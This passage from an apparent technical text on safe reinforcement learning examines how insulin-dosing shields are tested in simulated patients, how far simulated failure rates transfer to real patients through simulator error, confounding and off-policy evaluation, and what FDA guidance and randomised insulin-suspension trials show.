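The comparison system needs tuning as careful as the filter's. Tomilin and colleagues changed one general training setting, which raised the reward of three algorithms on a block-pushing task from 25–34 to about 81 and put them ahead of a fourth. A developer who tuned only the favoured method could have produced either ranking. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, treat such choices as part of the experiment's design. For a filter, that means giving the unfiltered policy and any simpler filter the same number of tuning attempts as the filter being tested, and reporting how many settings were tried for each.

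## Shielded insulin advice for simulated patients

Too much insulin can lower blood glucose enough to cause confusion, seizures or death within hours, while too little lets glucose rise, which damages blood vessels and nerves over years. A filter that blocked every dose would prevent overdoses but leave the diabetes untreated.

*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) tested a shield for insulin advice from a learned policy on simulated patients. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, while people with type 2 usually make some but respond poorly to it. A pump can supply a steady background flow of insulin, and patients take extra doses (boluses) with meals or to correct high glucose.

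### Measuring glucose control

Time in range is the share of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. Glucose below this range is hypoglycaemia, and glucose above it is hyperglycaemia. The coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of glucose divided by its mean, measures how much glucose varies.

The risk index is the average over time of

10 · f(G)², where f(G) = 1.509 · ((ln G)^1.084 − 5.381)

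and G is glucose in mg/dL. The risk is zero at about 112 mg/dL and reaches nearly 8 at either end of the target range. It is about 22 at both 50 and 250 mg/dL, so a fall of 20 below the range counts as much as a rise of 70 above it.

None of these is a failure rate. A patient with 85% time in range may spend the other 15% slightly above 180 or dangerously below 70. To judge whether a filter prevents insulin overdoses, we also need to know how often hypoglycaemia occurs.

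### One patient for training, nine for testing

The simulator uses differential equations to track food, glucose and insulin through the body, and builds on the UVA/Padova model. Its 30 virtual patients are ten children, ten adolescents and ten adults. Each patient has three versions: type 1 diabetes with a pump, type 2 with a pump, and type 2 without a pump. The type 2 versions are the same patients with altered parameters, such as a higher body weight and a weaker response to insulin.

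Every five minutes, the policy can recommend a bolus, some carbohydrate, both or neither. It receives the glucose sensor's reading, the amount of insulin still active from earlier boluses, and the time and size of the next scheduled meal. It doesn't control the background insulin.

Kwon and colleagues trained policies with eight algorithms that limit accumulated cost, including constrained policy optimization (CPO). Each algorithm produced a separate policy for each of the nine combinations of age group and diabetes setting. They trained each policy on only one patient for five million steps, or about 48 years of simulated treatment, then tested it on the nine other patients in the same group for seven days each. The table gives results without the shield for five of the algorithms.

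| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, unseen patients | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, unseen patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% | 74.4% | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.3 | 20.0 |

Time in range was 8 to 13 percentage points lower for unseen patients than for training patients with every algorithm except PCPO, which had not learned to control glucose even in its training patient. The other seven met two example limits with their training patients, a time in range above 80% and a risk index below 5, but each missed both with unseen patients. Results for both groups cover seven days, so longer episodes don't explain the drop.

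Some of the drop may instead occur because the training patients are easier to treat than the test patients. Researchers could check this by training a policy on each test patient and measuring how well it does on that patient. This would also give a rough estimate of the best achievable control, which the study doesn't provide. Without that estimate, we can't calculate what share of the avoidable failures the shield removed.

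The unshielded policies already had some protection. The simulator rejects boluses when measured glucose is below 70 mg/dL, requires an hour between boluses, and allows at most eight a day. The comparison therefore measures what the shield adds to these rules.

### How the shield works

The shield needs a forecast for each possible action. Its forecasting model is a neural network that has learned several basic patterns of glucose change. For a new patient, it finds the mixture of patterns that best fits the patient's own recent data, without further training. At each decision, the shield does the following:

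1. It takes the bolus sizes that the policy considers most likely and pairs each with every available amount of carbohydrate.
2. It forecasts the patient's glucose after each of these candidate actions.
3. It penalises any candidate whose forecast falls below 80 mg/dL or rises above a threshold set somewhat below 180.
4. It selects an action using the adjusted probabilities.

Forecasts matter because a bolus works for hours, so a second correction given before the first has taken full effect can push glucose too low. In *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation*, Liu, Zhang and Zhou (2025) identify such stacked corrections and overdoses before meals as weaknesses of existing learned controllers.

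The shield behaves differently when glucose is already low:

| Present glucose | Shield's behaviour |
|---|---|
| 80 mg/dL or above | Checks candidate actions by forecasting |
| 60 to 80 mg/dL | Switches forecasting off and relies on the policy |
| Below 60 mg/dL | Recommends rescue carbohydrate, such as 15 g, and blocks boluses |

Kwon and colleagues switched forecasting off in the middle zone because small errors there made the shield overreact, for example by repeatedly recommending carbohydrate. But hypoglycaemia begins at 70 and the shield's rescue rule applies only below 60, so a patient can be hypoglycaemic for some time before the rule takes effect. The simulator blocks boluses below 70, and a separate shield rule discourages large ones between 70 and 180, but neither rule supplies carbohydrate. Until glucose drops below 60, the patient depends on the policy to recommend it.

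For the seven algorithms that had learned to control glucose, the shield was active in 28% to 34% of decisions. It also made the evaluation 33 to 41 times slower. That slowdown would rule out the shield for many robots, but a treatment decision is needed only every five minutes, which leaves much more time for computation.

### What the probability bound covers

Kwon and colleagues prove a bound on the risk of hypoglycaemia. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − α, the forecast never overestimates glucose by more than ε during the forecast period. If the shield permits only actions with forecasts that stay at or above 70 + ε, then after a permitted action

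P(glucose stays at or above 70 throughout the forecast) ≥ 1 − α

With ε = 10, the lowest forecast value is at least 80, so if the forecast is at most 10 too high, the true value is at least 70.

The bound applies to actions that pass the check, but the shield can still select an action that fails it. The shield multiplies the probability of a risky action by e^β, where β is −5, −10 or −15, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add to 1. If the policy gives a risky action a high enough probability, the shield can still select it often under a mild penalty. Suppose the policy gives a risky dose a probability of 99% and a safe one 1%. With β = −5, the shield still selects the risky dose 40% of the time. With β = −10, it does so less than 0.5% of the time.

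A shield can instead block such actions. The glucose controller in *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (2026) has hard shields that suppress insulin when glucose is clearly too low or falling.

The bound also does not cover bolus sizes to which the policy assigns low probability, because the shield never checks them. If the shield penalises every dose it does check, the unchecked doses become more likely. The bound does not apply between 60 and 80 mg/dL either, where forecasting is off.

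Everything then depends on α, which the study's margin doesn't determine. Kwon and colleagues chose a margin of 10 mg/dL because it is about twice the model's root mean square error, which was 4.4 mg/dL for forecasts of up to two hours. But for unseen patients, their appendix gives much larger average errors, from 8 mg/dL for adults with type 2 and a pump to 30 mg/dL for children with type 1. In five of the nine groups, the average error exceeded the margin. Only overestimates can break the guarantee, but with errors this large, overestimates of more than 10 mg/dL must be common unless the model nearly always underestimates.

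Even a small α would not ensure a safe week. Kwon and colleagues call the result a "finite-horizon safety check" in their conference slides. If the forecast covers two hours, a week contains 84 such periods. With an independent 1% risk in each, the chance of at least one episode of hypoglycaemia would be 57%. To keep the weekly risk below 5%, α would have to be about 0.06%. The policy can also recommend another bolus an hour later, which changes the glucose levels predicted by the first forecast. The shield doesn't cap total risk across the week, so the bound can't support a limit on weekly failures.

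### Gains in time in range

The table shows how many percentage points of time in range the shield added on unseen patients.

| Algorithm | Type 1 | Type 2 with a pump | Type 2 without a pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lag | +8.1 | +14.2 | +4.5 |
| CPO | +4.7 | +13.5 | +5.2 |
| RCPO | +6.9 | +12.7 | +0.9 |
| CRPO | +7.8 | +8.0 | +11.8 |
| TRPO-Lag | +5.8 | +4.1 | +0.7 |
| FOCOPS | +3.1 | +3.5 | +5.4 |
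| CUP | −0.2 | +4.2 | +3.7 |
| PCPO | −0.1 | +2.0 | +2.9 |
| Average | +4.5 | +7.8 | +4.4 |

The gains of 13 to 14 points given in the study's abstract, for PPO-Lag and CPO, are the two largest in the table. They occurred only in simulated patients with type 2 diabetes who used a pump. In that group, CPO reached a time in range of 95%. The average gain over all 24 combinations was 5.6 points.

For type 1, Kwon and colleagues report an average gain of 6.08 points, but their eight results average 4.5. Without CUP and PCPO, the two algorithms whose time in range fell slightly, the average is 6.06. Kwon and colleagues therefore seem to have left those two out of the reported average, although they don't say so.

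With the shield, 14 of the 24 combinations met both example limits (an average time in range above 80% and an average risk index below 5), compared with only 2 without it. These are averages over patients, so a combination that met both limits may still include a patient whose glucose was badly controlled.

The shield brought four algorithms (PPO-Lag, CPO, RCPO and CRPO) back to about the time in range they had achieved on their training patients. TRPO-Lag, FOCOPS and CUP remained 4 to 10 points below theirs.

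The shield did very little for PCPO, whose time in range stayed at or below 45% in every setting. Apart from the rescue rule, the shield has no fallback policy to take over treatment. It mostly chooses among the trained policy's proposals, and PCPO's were poor. An engineer would gain more from training a better policy than from improving the forecasts.

Glucose also became less stable in some cases. Without a pump, the coefficient of variation rose by 4 to 5 points for PPO-Lag, RCPO and TRPO-Lag. Kwon and colleagues think the likely cause is rescue carbohydrate, which makes glucose rise suddenly. This fits the increase in hyperglycaemia that all three algorithms also had with the shield, and counting the rescue meals would show whether it is right. Kwon and colleagues regard a small increase in variation as acceptable when hypoglycaemia and the risk index both fall, as they did here.

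### Fewer lows, more highs

Kwon and colleagues also tested a filter made of simple rules. When glucose is below 70 mg/dL, the filter gives carbohydrate and blocks boluses. When glucose is below 100 and falling, it blocks boluses but gives no carbohydrate. When glucose is above 250, it forces a correction if less than 2 units of insulin are still active.

The next table averages the event rates in the appendix over all eight algorithms.

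| Setting | Filter | Hypoglycaemia | Hyperglycaemia | Time in range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | None | 11.4% | 6.8% | 73.3% |
| Type 1 | Simple rules | 2.9% | 15.4% | 70.5% |
| Type 1 | Shield | 7.1% | 6.2% | 77.9% |
| Type 2 with a pump | None | 9.7% | 6.4% | 73.1% |
| Type 2 with a pump | Simple rules | 3.7% | 13.6% | 69.2% |
| Type 2 with a pump | Shield | 6.3% | 5.7% | 80.3% |
| Type 2 without a pump | None | 14.3% | 4.6% | 72.8% |
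| Type 2 without a pump | Simple rules | 4.6% | 10.6% | 72.1% |
| Type 2 without a pump | Shield | 8.9% | 4.9% | 76.8% |

The shield reduced hypoglycaemia in all 24 combinations of algorithm and setting, by a little over a third on average. This reduction is better evidence of safety than the gains in time in range. But the simple rules reduced hypoglycaemia by more than two thirds, and had a lower rate than the shield in 21 of the 24.

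The rules also increased hyperglycaemia. With them, the risk index was worse than with no filter in 23 combinations, and time in range was lower in 18. For PPO-Lag in type 1 diabetes, the rules cut hypoglycaemia from 13.3% to 3.5%, but raised hyperglycaemia from 2.0% to 14.2% and the risk index from 5.5 to 9.4.

Which filter is better depends on how the evaluator defined failure and task performance in advance. If hypoglycaemia is the failure and time in range is the measure of task performance, the rules prevent more failures but reduce time in range by an average of 1 to 4 points. They might pass a non-inferiority test with a margin of 5 points. The shield does better on the risk index because the index also counts how far glucose rises. Clinicians would need to decide how much extra hyperglycaemia is acceptable for each episode of hypoglycaemia avoided.

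Kwon and colleagues attribute the poor control under the rules to overcorrection. A forced dose of insulin can push glucose too low. The rules then give carbohydrate, which pushes it too high again. The simulator may make this worse because it suspends its usual one-hour gap between meals when glucose is below 70, so the rules could give carbohydrate repeatedly before the first portion took effect.

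Better rules might avoid much of this. The researchers tuned the shield's penalty for each algorithm, but the rules used fixed thresholds. The rules also could not stop the background insulin, as real pumps do when they suspend delivery at low glucose. The poor results are therefore weak evidence about insulin suspension in real patients, which a later section covers.

The event rates are hard to interpret. They are percentages, but they can't simply be shares of time below 70 and above 180 mg/dL, because they don't add up to 100% with time in range. For CPO in type 1 without a filter, the total is 94.5%. They also don't give the chance that a patient has at least one episode of hypoglycaemia in a week, which is the failure probability that a stated limit would need. And because the cut-off for hypoglycaemia is 70, they don't distinguish a brief dip to 68 from an hour at 45. An evaluator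 could address these problems by reporting how many patients fell below 54 mg/dL, the study's usual threshold for severe hypoglycaemia, at least once during the seven days.

### Three training runs per policy

Each result is an average over three random seeds, and some results vary greatly between seeds. For RCPO in type 2 patients with a pump, the hypoglycaemia rate with the shield was 10.2%, with a standard deviation of 14.1 percentage points, so at least one of the trained policies must have done far worse than another.

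The largest gain without a pump, 11.8 points for CRPO, may come from a single run. With the shield, CRPO's standard deviation is exactly zero on all five measures, although its results varied without the shield. Three separately trained policies are very unlikely to give identical results.

The main results can be checked against a second set of tests in the appendix, which Kwon and colleagues ran to see what happens when patients don't follow all the advice. These tests include runs with full compliance, as in the main experiment. In those runs, CPO gained an average of 3.5 points over the three diabetes settings, compared with 7.8 in the main results. PPO-Lag gained 5.6, compared with 8.9. The second set should, if anything, overstate the shield's benefit, because the researchers tried four penalties and reported the one with the highest time in range.

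This set also gives the standard deviation of each gain. With three seeds, a 95% interval extends about 2.5 standard deviations either side of the average. The interval for CPO's gain is 3.0 to 4.0 points, but PPO-Lag's is −4 to 15, and most of the others also include zero. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, since time in range rose in 22 of the 24 combinations in the main experiment.

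When patients accepted only 75% of the recommendations, the shield's average gain in time in range across the eight algorithms fell from 4.9 points to 3.2, and it was still 3.2 when they accepted half. The shield's benefit depended less on compliance than that of TCAS, whose risk ratio rose sixfold when one pilot ignored it. A patient who skips a recommended bolus usually ends up with high glucose, which is less immediately dangerous than a near-collision. Skipping rescue carbohydrate is much riskier, and the average gain doesn't show how often that led to severe hypoglycaemia.

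## What a simulated failure rate says about real patients

The insulin shield in the previous section reduced hypoglycaemia by a little over a third in simulated patients. For that result to hold in real patients, five premises must be true.

| Premise | How it could be false for an insulin shield |
|---|---|
| The simulator counts the right failures | It counts brief dips below 70 mg/dL, but most of the harm comes from deep or long ones |
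| The simulated patients resemble the real ones | Some real patients have kidney disease, and none of the simulated ones do |
| Simulated patients respond to treatment as real ones do | Insulin acts for longer in real patients, so doses overlap more |
| Staff, patients and devices behave as they do in the simulator | A sensor reads too high, or a nurse acts on the advice an hour late |
| The filter doesn't rely on the simulator's errors | The shield's forecasts repeat a mistake in the simulator's equations |

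More simulated runs reduce sampling error but can't establish any of these premises, and a single false premise can undo the benefit. For example, the shield's rescue rule takes effect only when the sensor reads below 60 mg/dL. If a real sensor reads 15 mg/dL too high, the patient's glucose will fall below 45 before the rule takes effect, however well the simulator models insulin.

Gross computed his sepsis shield from the ICU-Sepsis model and tested the policy in the same model. If a treatment wrongly looks safe in that model, the shield is more likely to select it, and the policy scores better for using it. Choudhary and colleagues also train and test learning algorithms in the same model. This is fine for a benchmark meant to compare algorithms, but they point out that it doesn't test whether the policies work elsewhere.

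A developer who wants to make a claim about patients could build one model from half the records, design the filter with it, and test the filter in a second model built from the other half. This would expose treatments that looked safe by luck in the first half, but not errors that both halves share.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a simulator's transition probabilities are nearly right. We can measure the error at each step by the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the simulated and real probabilities of any event at the next step. If this distance is at most ε in every state and for every action, then over T steps

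|real failure probability − simulated failure probability| ≤ ε · T

If a real patient and a simulated one are in the same state and follow the same policy, their next-state probabilities differ by at most ε. We can therefore pair their random transitions so that they move to the same next state with probability at least 1 − ε. If they start in the same state, the chance that their states diverge within T steps is at most εT. Unless their states diverge, either both patients fail or neither does, so their failure probabilities over T steps differ by at most εT.

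A policy that decides every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. The table gives the largest possible error in the failure probability, in percentage points.

| Error per step (ε) | One day (288 steps) | One week (2,016 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 28.8 | No useful limit |
| 0.0001 | 2.9 | 20.2 |
| 0.00001 | 0.3 | 2.0 |

With an error of 0.001 per step, a simulated failure rate of 1% per day would be compatible with a real rate of almost 30%. The bound on the error doubles when comparing two policies, because both failure rates can be wrong.

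The bound is pessimistic but not unreasonable. Suppose a simulator leaves out a pump fault that has a 0.1% chance of causing a failure in each five-minute step. The simulator could then show no failures in a million runs, while 25% of real patients would have a failure each day. Most simulator errors have a smaller effect because some concern harmless states and others partly cancel out.

Showing that ε is small enough is practically impossible. ε must be at most 0.000035 to limit the error over a day to one percentage point. Estimating even one transition probability to that precision takes about 1.5 billion observations, according to the interval formula in the section on failure limits.

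Total variation is also a poor measure for glucose models. If the predictions of two deterministic models always differ by 1 mg/dL, their total variation distance is 1, the largest possible value, even though the difference hardly matters. Running the same policy in the simulator and on real patients, then comparing the outcomes of whole episodes, is usually more informative.

### Whether the direction of an effect carries over

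A simulator might get the direction of a filter's effect right even if it gets the size wrong. This is often a reasonable hope, because the filtered and unfiltered runs share many of the simulator's errors. If failures are half as common in simulated patients as in real ones, both with and without the filter, the simulated absolute reduction in the failure rate is half the real one, but the risk ratio is correct.

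The hope is mistaken when the simulator's error affects one treatment more than the other. For the invented disease from the section on V_min, a filter that replaces the gentle treatment with the strong one reduces simulated deaths from 20% to 15%.

Now suppose that both rates for the gentle treatment are wrong by two percentage points, and in each four-hour block it really kills 3% of patients instead of 5% and cures 22% instead of 20%. Only 12% of patients eventually die under it, so the filter raises deaths to 15% instead of reducing them.

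The direction of the difference between two failure rates in real patients is certain only if the simulated difference is larger than the combined error in the two rates. Large simulated differences are therefore better evidence of direction than small ones. The direction is least certain when the fallback is a treatment that the simulator models poorly.

### Models from physiology and models from records

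Some clinical simulators, such as the UVA/Padova glucose simulator, calculate treatment effects from equations. The equations can predict the effect of a dose that no doctor has tried, and the prediction doesn't depend on why the dose is given. But the predictions may be wrong if the equations leave out factors such as exercise, infection or a blocked pump.

Simulated failure rates depend on each simulated patient's parameters. The insulin shield's largest gains occurred in simulated type 2 patients, which Kwon and colleagues made by altering simulated type 1 patients. We therefore have less reason to expect gains of that size in real people than if the simulator had used type 2 data.

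The ICU-Sepsis model is built from counts of what happened to past patients and has no equations for physiology. It replaces rare treatments with common ones, so an unfiltered policy's reckless doses would do no more harm in the model than ordinary care, and the model would not show the benefit of a filter that blocked them.

One way to check such a model is to run it with the clinicians' own policy and compare the results with the patient records. ICU-Sepsis matches the records closely on survival, with 78% in the model and 77% in the data. This is only modest evidence, because the model's probabilities come from those same patients. The model does worse on a harder test, the length of treatment, which averages 9.2 four-hour blocks in the model and 13.3 in the data, a difference of about 30%. This is probably because each state leaves out the patient's history, though removing rare treatments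 may also contribute. The model's estimate of deaths within a fixed number of days could therefore be wrong even though overall survival is right.

Choudhary and colleagues warn against using the model to draw conclusions about treating real patients, partly because vasopressor doses should change gradually. Abrupt changes can cause high blood pressure or an irregular heartbeat, but the model's best policy depends only on the current state and may change the dose suddenly. The records also date from 2001 to 2012, and a policy learned from them may do worse if standards of care have changed.

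*MedGym* combines the two approaches. Wang and colleagues start with simplified equations for physiology and train a neural network to correct them using patient records. The simulator can predict a patient's state after any length of time, whereas a model that advances in four-hour blocks can't test a filter that reacts within minutes. Each patient's model is trained only on that patient's record. If a patient received only high doses, the record contains no direct evidence of how they would respond to a low one, so the prediction depends on the equations and the network's extrapolation.

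### When doctors had reasons the records omit

Medical records leave out some of the reasons doctors choose a treatment. If one of these missing reasons also affects the outcome, it distorts the treatment's apparent effect, which is called confounding. For example, a drug that doctors reserve for the sickest patients can look deadly even if it helps them.

*Safety Certificate against Latent Variables with Partially Unidentifiable Dynamics* (Jing and Nakahira, 2025) gives a numerical example, which we restate in terms of two drugs. Half of the patients are robust and half are frail. Doctors can tell them apart, but the records don't show which patients are which. Doctors give drug A to half of the robust patients and drug B to everyone else.

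| Share of patients who stay safe | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Robust patients | 100% | 90% |
| Frail patients | 10% | 100% |
| All recipients in the records | 100% | 96.7% |
| All patients, if everyone received the drug | 55% | 95% |

Drug A looks perfectly safe in the records because no frail patient received it. A filter built from these records would replace drug B with drug A. This would reduce failures from 3.3% to zero in a simulator built from the same records, but increase them from 5% to 45% in reality. Records from a million more patients would not help, because doctors would have chosen their treatments the same way.

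Jing and Nakahira also tested the problem on a simulated car. The recorded drivers braked harder on slippery roads, but the records didn't include how slippery the roads were. The filter had to give the car at least an 80% chance of obeying the speed limits for ten steps. A filter similar to Cosner and colleagues' design missed this target when it relied on the recorded probabilities, but a filter with corrected risk estimates met it. The test supplied those estimates ready-made, so it shows that a correction would be valuable but doesn't show whether developers can easily obtain one.

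One way to get a correction is to use a mediator, a recorded quantity through which the treatment has its whole effect. The concentration of a drug in the blood might qualify. But the method fails if the hidden factor affects the mediator directly, for instance if frail patients clear the drug more slowly. Jing and Nakahira's framework also assumes that the hidden factor depends only on the present recorded state, not on its own past values. This might be roughly true of road conditions, but a patient who is frail today will probably be frail tomorrow.

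### Estimating a new policy's results from old records

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a policy would have done, using records of patients whom doctors treated in their own way. The simplest version gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembles what the new policy would have chosen. Each patient's weight is

w = Π π(aₜ | sₜ) / b(aₜ | sₜ)

Here π is the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded treatment aₜ in state sₜ, and b is the probability that the doctors would choose it. The estimated failure probability is the sum of w over the patients who had a failure, divided by the total number of patients.

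Suppose doctors make one decision per patient and give the strong treatment to 20% of patients. To evaluate a policy that always gives that treatment, we assign these patients a weight of 1/0.2 = 5 and the others a weight of zero. If 3% of all patients received the strong treatment and died, the policy's estimated death rate is 5 · 3% = 15%.

If a policy always picks one treatment in each state, a patient counts only if the doctors matched the policy's choice at every decision, so few patients count when there are many decisions. The table assumes 17,000 patients and 13 decisions per patient, which is about the average in the sepsis data.

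| Chance that doctors agree with the policy at each decision | Patients who count |
|---|---|
| 95% | 8,700 |
| 90% | 4,300 |
| 80% | 930 |
| 50% | 2 |

The filtered and unfiltered policies differ only where the filter intervenes, so evidence about the filter's effect has to come from patients in those situations. The effect is hardest to estimate when either the blocked action or its replacement departs from past practice. If the filter replaces reckless doses with ordinary care, there may be plenty of records of ordinary care but none of the reckless doses, and we could then estimate the failure rate with the filter but not without it. If the replacement is the unusual treatment, we may be able to estimate only the failure rate without the filter.

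Evaluators can also fit a model to the records and run the policy in it, which is how they use ICU-Sepsis. This avoids extreme weights, but the model's predictions are guesses wherever data are scarce. "Doubly robust" methods combine a model with weights and work if either one is right.

None of these methods removes confounding by itself. In the two-drug example, 25% of patients received drug A, and all of them stayed safe. If each of them is given a weight of 4, the estimated safety of a policy that always uses drug A is 100%, but the true figure is 55%.

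Estimated reductions in mortality can be implausibly large. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that its learned policy for treating sepsis reduced estimated mortality by 78% compared with clinicians' decisions. Both earlier estimates of avoidable deaths were far lower, at 43% in the ICU-Sepsis model, which comes from the same hospital database, and 12% in Rhee and colleagues' clinical review. The patients and definitions differ, but most of the gap is much more likely to come from errors in the 78% estimate than from a policy that could save more than three quarters of the patients whom doctors lose.

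Yan and colleagues write that learned policies are reliable only in the range of situations and treatments that the data cover, so they train a classifier to recognise that range and they penalise policies that leave it. They prove that, under their assumptions, the policy is very likely to stay within the range for a given number of steps. This protects against choosing treatments with too little data, but not against confounding. Both drugs in the example are common in the records, so such a classifier would allow either one.

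### What regulators ask of a simulator

In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted the UVA/Padova simulator as a substitute for animal trials of automated insulin delivery in type 1 diabetes, but not for studies in people. The decision doesn't automatically extend to versions of the simulator that model type 2 diabetes or to simulators of other diseases.

The FDA's guidance for medical devices in general is *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023). It applies to models based on physics, physiological mechanisms or other first principles. Pathmanathan, an FDA scientist, explains in a 2024 presentation of the same title that it excludes standalone statistical and machine learning models. For hybrid models, it covers only the first-principles part. The guidance therefore covers a glucose simulator and part of *MedGym*,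 but not ICU-Sepsis.

The process starts with the question of interest, which must be about the real world, not the model. Pathmanathan gives "Is the device safe?" as an example of one that is too broad. For an insulin shield, a suitable question might be whether it lowers the share of adults with type 1 diabetes whose glucose falls below 54 mg/dL in a week.

The developer then states the context of use, which describes what the model does and what other evidence will help answer the question. The next step is to assess model risk, the possibility that the model leads to a wrong decision that harms someone. The FDA's *M15 General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2026), a guidance for drugs that borrows from the same engineering standard, derives model risk from ratings of the model's influence on the decision compared with other evidence, and of the consequence of a wrong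 decision. The table applies this to the shield, with ratings chosen for illustration.

| Decision that the simulator informs | Influence | Consequence of a wrong decision | Model risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which shield settings to try in a closely supervised trial | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Whether that trial can start without animal tests | High | Medium | Medium to high |
| Whether patients can use the shield at home without a trial | High | High | High |

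The same simulator could be good enough for the first decision but far from good enough for the last, because higher model risk requires stronger evidence of credibility.

That evidence includes verification, which checks that the software solves its equations correctly, and validation, which compares the results with the real world. Pathmanathan lists several other kinds, including whether the model reproduces behaviour that nobody built into it. The length of treatment in ICU-Sepsis is one such test. Developers should set a target level for each kind of evidence before they collect it. For a laboratory validation, the levels range from one sample to a statistically relevant number. Developers then judge whether the planned evidence would be adequate, and judge again once they have the results.

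The FDA's guidance *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* covers devices that measure a patient's condition and adjust treatment in response. Under this guidance, how developers should test a device depends partly on its sensor, its level of automation, its patients and the training of its users. RegDesk, a regulatory compliance company, advises that computational patient models should account for variation between patients and within the same patient, and that developers should compare the models' predictions with independent data.

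Regulators have become more open to simulation since 2025, mainly for drugs. The European Medicines Agency (2026) adopted the M15 guideline in January 2026, and the FDA issued it in June. Unlike the device guidance, M15 covers machine learning models. It tells developers to consider overfitting and encourages validation on independent data, which it says can be essential.

In March 2026, the FDA published draft guidance on alternatives to animal testing for drugs, including computer simulation. Developers would have to define the context of use and show that the method is relevant to human biology, reliable, and adequate for the decision. National Law Review's *Beyond Animal Testing* (2026) describes a September 2026 rule that explicitly counts computer modelling among nonclinical tests. The rule takes effect on 4 February 2027 unless significant objections lead the FDA to withdraw it. The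 article also cites the FDA as saying that using a method in one regulatory review does not amount to general approval.

These drug documents don't directly govern software that filters treatment decisions. They also concern evidence that developers gather before or alongside human trials, so none of them justifies treating a simulated failure rate as a measured one.

### Correcting many simulated runs with a few real ones

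A small number of real trials can correct a large simulation. Suppose evaluators simulate 10,000 patients with a filter, and 6% have a failure. They also test the filter on 100 real patients and simulate each of them separately, starting from that patient's own measurements. The results for the 100 pairs are:

| | Simulated failure | No simulated failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failure | 6 | 4 | 10 |
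| No real failure | 1 | 89 | 90 |
| Total | 7 | 93 | 100 |

The simulator predicted 7 failures in this group and 10 occurred, so its failure rate was 3 percentage points too low. Adding 3 points to the 6% from the large simulation gives a corrected estimate of 9%. The general formula is

corrected rate = R + λ · (S_all − S_matched)

R is the failure rate in the real patients, S_matched is the rate in their simulated counterparts, and S_all is the rate in the large simulation. The example uses λ = 1, which gives 10% + (6% − 7%) = 9%. Statisticians call this approach prediction-powered inference.

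The simulator's average error affects S_all and S_matched equally, so it cancels out, provided that the 100 real patients are a random sample of the population that the large simulation represents. If they are volunteers who are healthier than that population, the corrected estimate can still be wrong.

Adding the simulation makes the estimate more precise. The 95% interval for the corrected rate is about 4.6% to 13.4%, compared with 4.1% to 15.9% from the real patients alone. This is about as precise as a trial with 180 real patients and no simulation.

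The gain depends on how well the simulator predicts which patients will fail. If its predictions were unrelated to the real outcomes, setting λ = 1 would make the interval wider than using the real data alone. A smaller λ gives the simulator less weight, and λ = 0 ignores it. Evaluators can estimate the best λ from the matched pairs, but that estimate is uncertain when there are few failures.

To measure how much a filter lowers failures, evaluators also need data from real patients treated without it. In a randomised trial, they can correct the simulated failure rate for each group separately, then subtract one corrected rate from the other. The correction applies only to the versions they tested. If the developer later changes the fallback, the simulator's error may change too, because the new fallback may depend on parts of the model that evaluators didn't check in the trial.

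With a small trial, this method can't confirm that a failure is rare. Suppose the simulated rate is 0.1%, and none of the 100 real patients or their simulated counterparts has a failure. The correction is then zero and the estimate stays at 0.1%, but 100 patients without a failure are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. A small trial is more useful for correcting estimates of common events or of continuous measurements such as time in range.

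Developers can also use real data to improve the simulator, for instance by adjusting how quickly insulin acts until the simulated glucose curves match the measured ones. They then need data from new patients to check whether the adjusted simulator predicts better, because it may fit only the patients whose data were used to adjust it.

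## From simulation to clinical use

One simple safety filter for insulin has already been tested on patients in randomised trials. When a glucose sensor reads below a set threshold, the filter stops the pump's background insulin for up to two hours, even if the patient is asleep. The policy is the pump's ordinary programme, which involves no learning, and the fallback action is to give no insulin.

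### Insulin suspension in randomised trials

Bergenstal, Klonoff and colleagues (2013), in *Threshold-Based Insulin-Pump Interruption for Reduction of Hypoglycemia*, tested this filter at home for three months with 247 people who had type 1 diabetes. They randomly assigned 121 patients to a pump with the filter and 126 to a pump without it. A night-time event was a sensor reading of 65 mg/dL or less that lasted more than 20 minutes without the patient using the pump's controls. A severe event was one that involved a coma, a seizure or a need for medical help.

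| Measure | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Night-time events per patient per week | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Average size of an event (depth × duration, in mg/dL × minutes) | 1,568 | 980 |
| Share of night-time readings below 70 mg/dL | 10.0% | 6.0% |
| Patients with a severe event, day or night | 4 of 126 | 0 of 121 |

Events became 32% rarer and 37.5% smaller. Together, these changes mean that total night-time exposure to low glucose fell by about 57%.

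The trial also had to show that the filter preserved average glucose control. It measured glycated haemoglobin, which reflects average glucose over the previous two to three months, with a non-inferiority margin of 0.4 percentage points. The difference between the groups was 0.05 points (95% interval −0.05 to 0.15), well within the margin.

The filter did not noticeably change average glucose overall, but it replaced some lows with later highs. Four hours after the start of a night-time event, mean glucose was 162 mg/dL with the filter and 140 mg/dL without it.

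The evidence on severe events is weak because, even if the filter made no difference, all four events would still occur in the unfiltered group about one time in 15. The trial enrolled only people who had at least two night-time events in a two-week trial period, so the absolute benefit would probably be smaller for others. Medtronic, which makes the pumps, paid for the trial and took part in the analysis.

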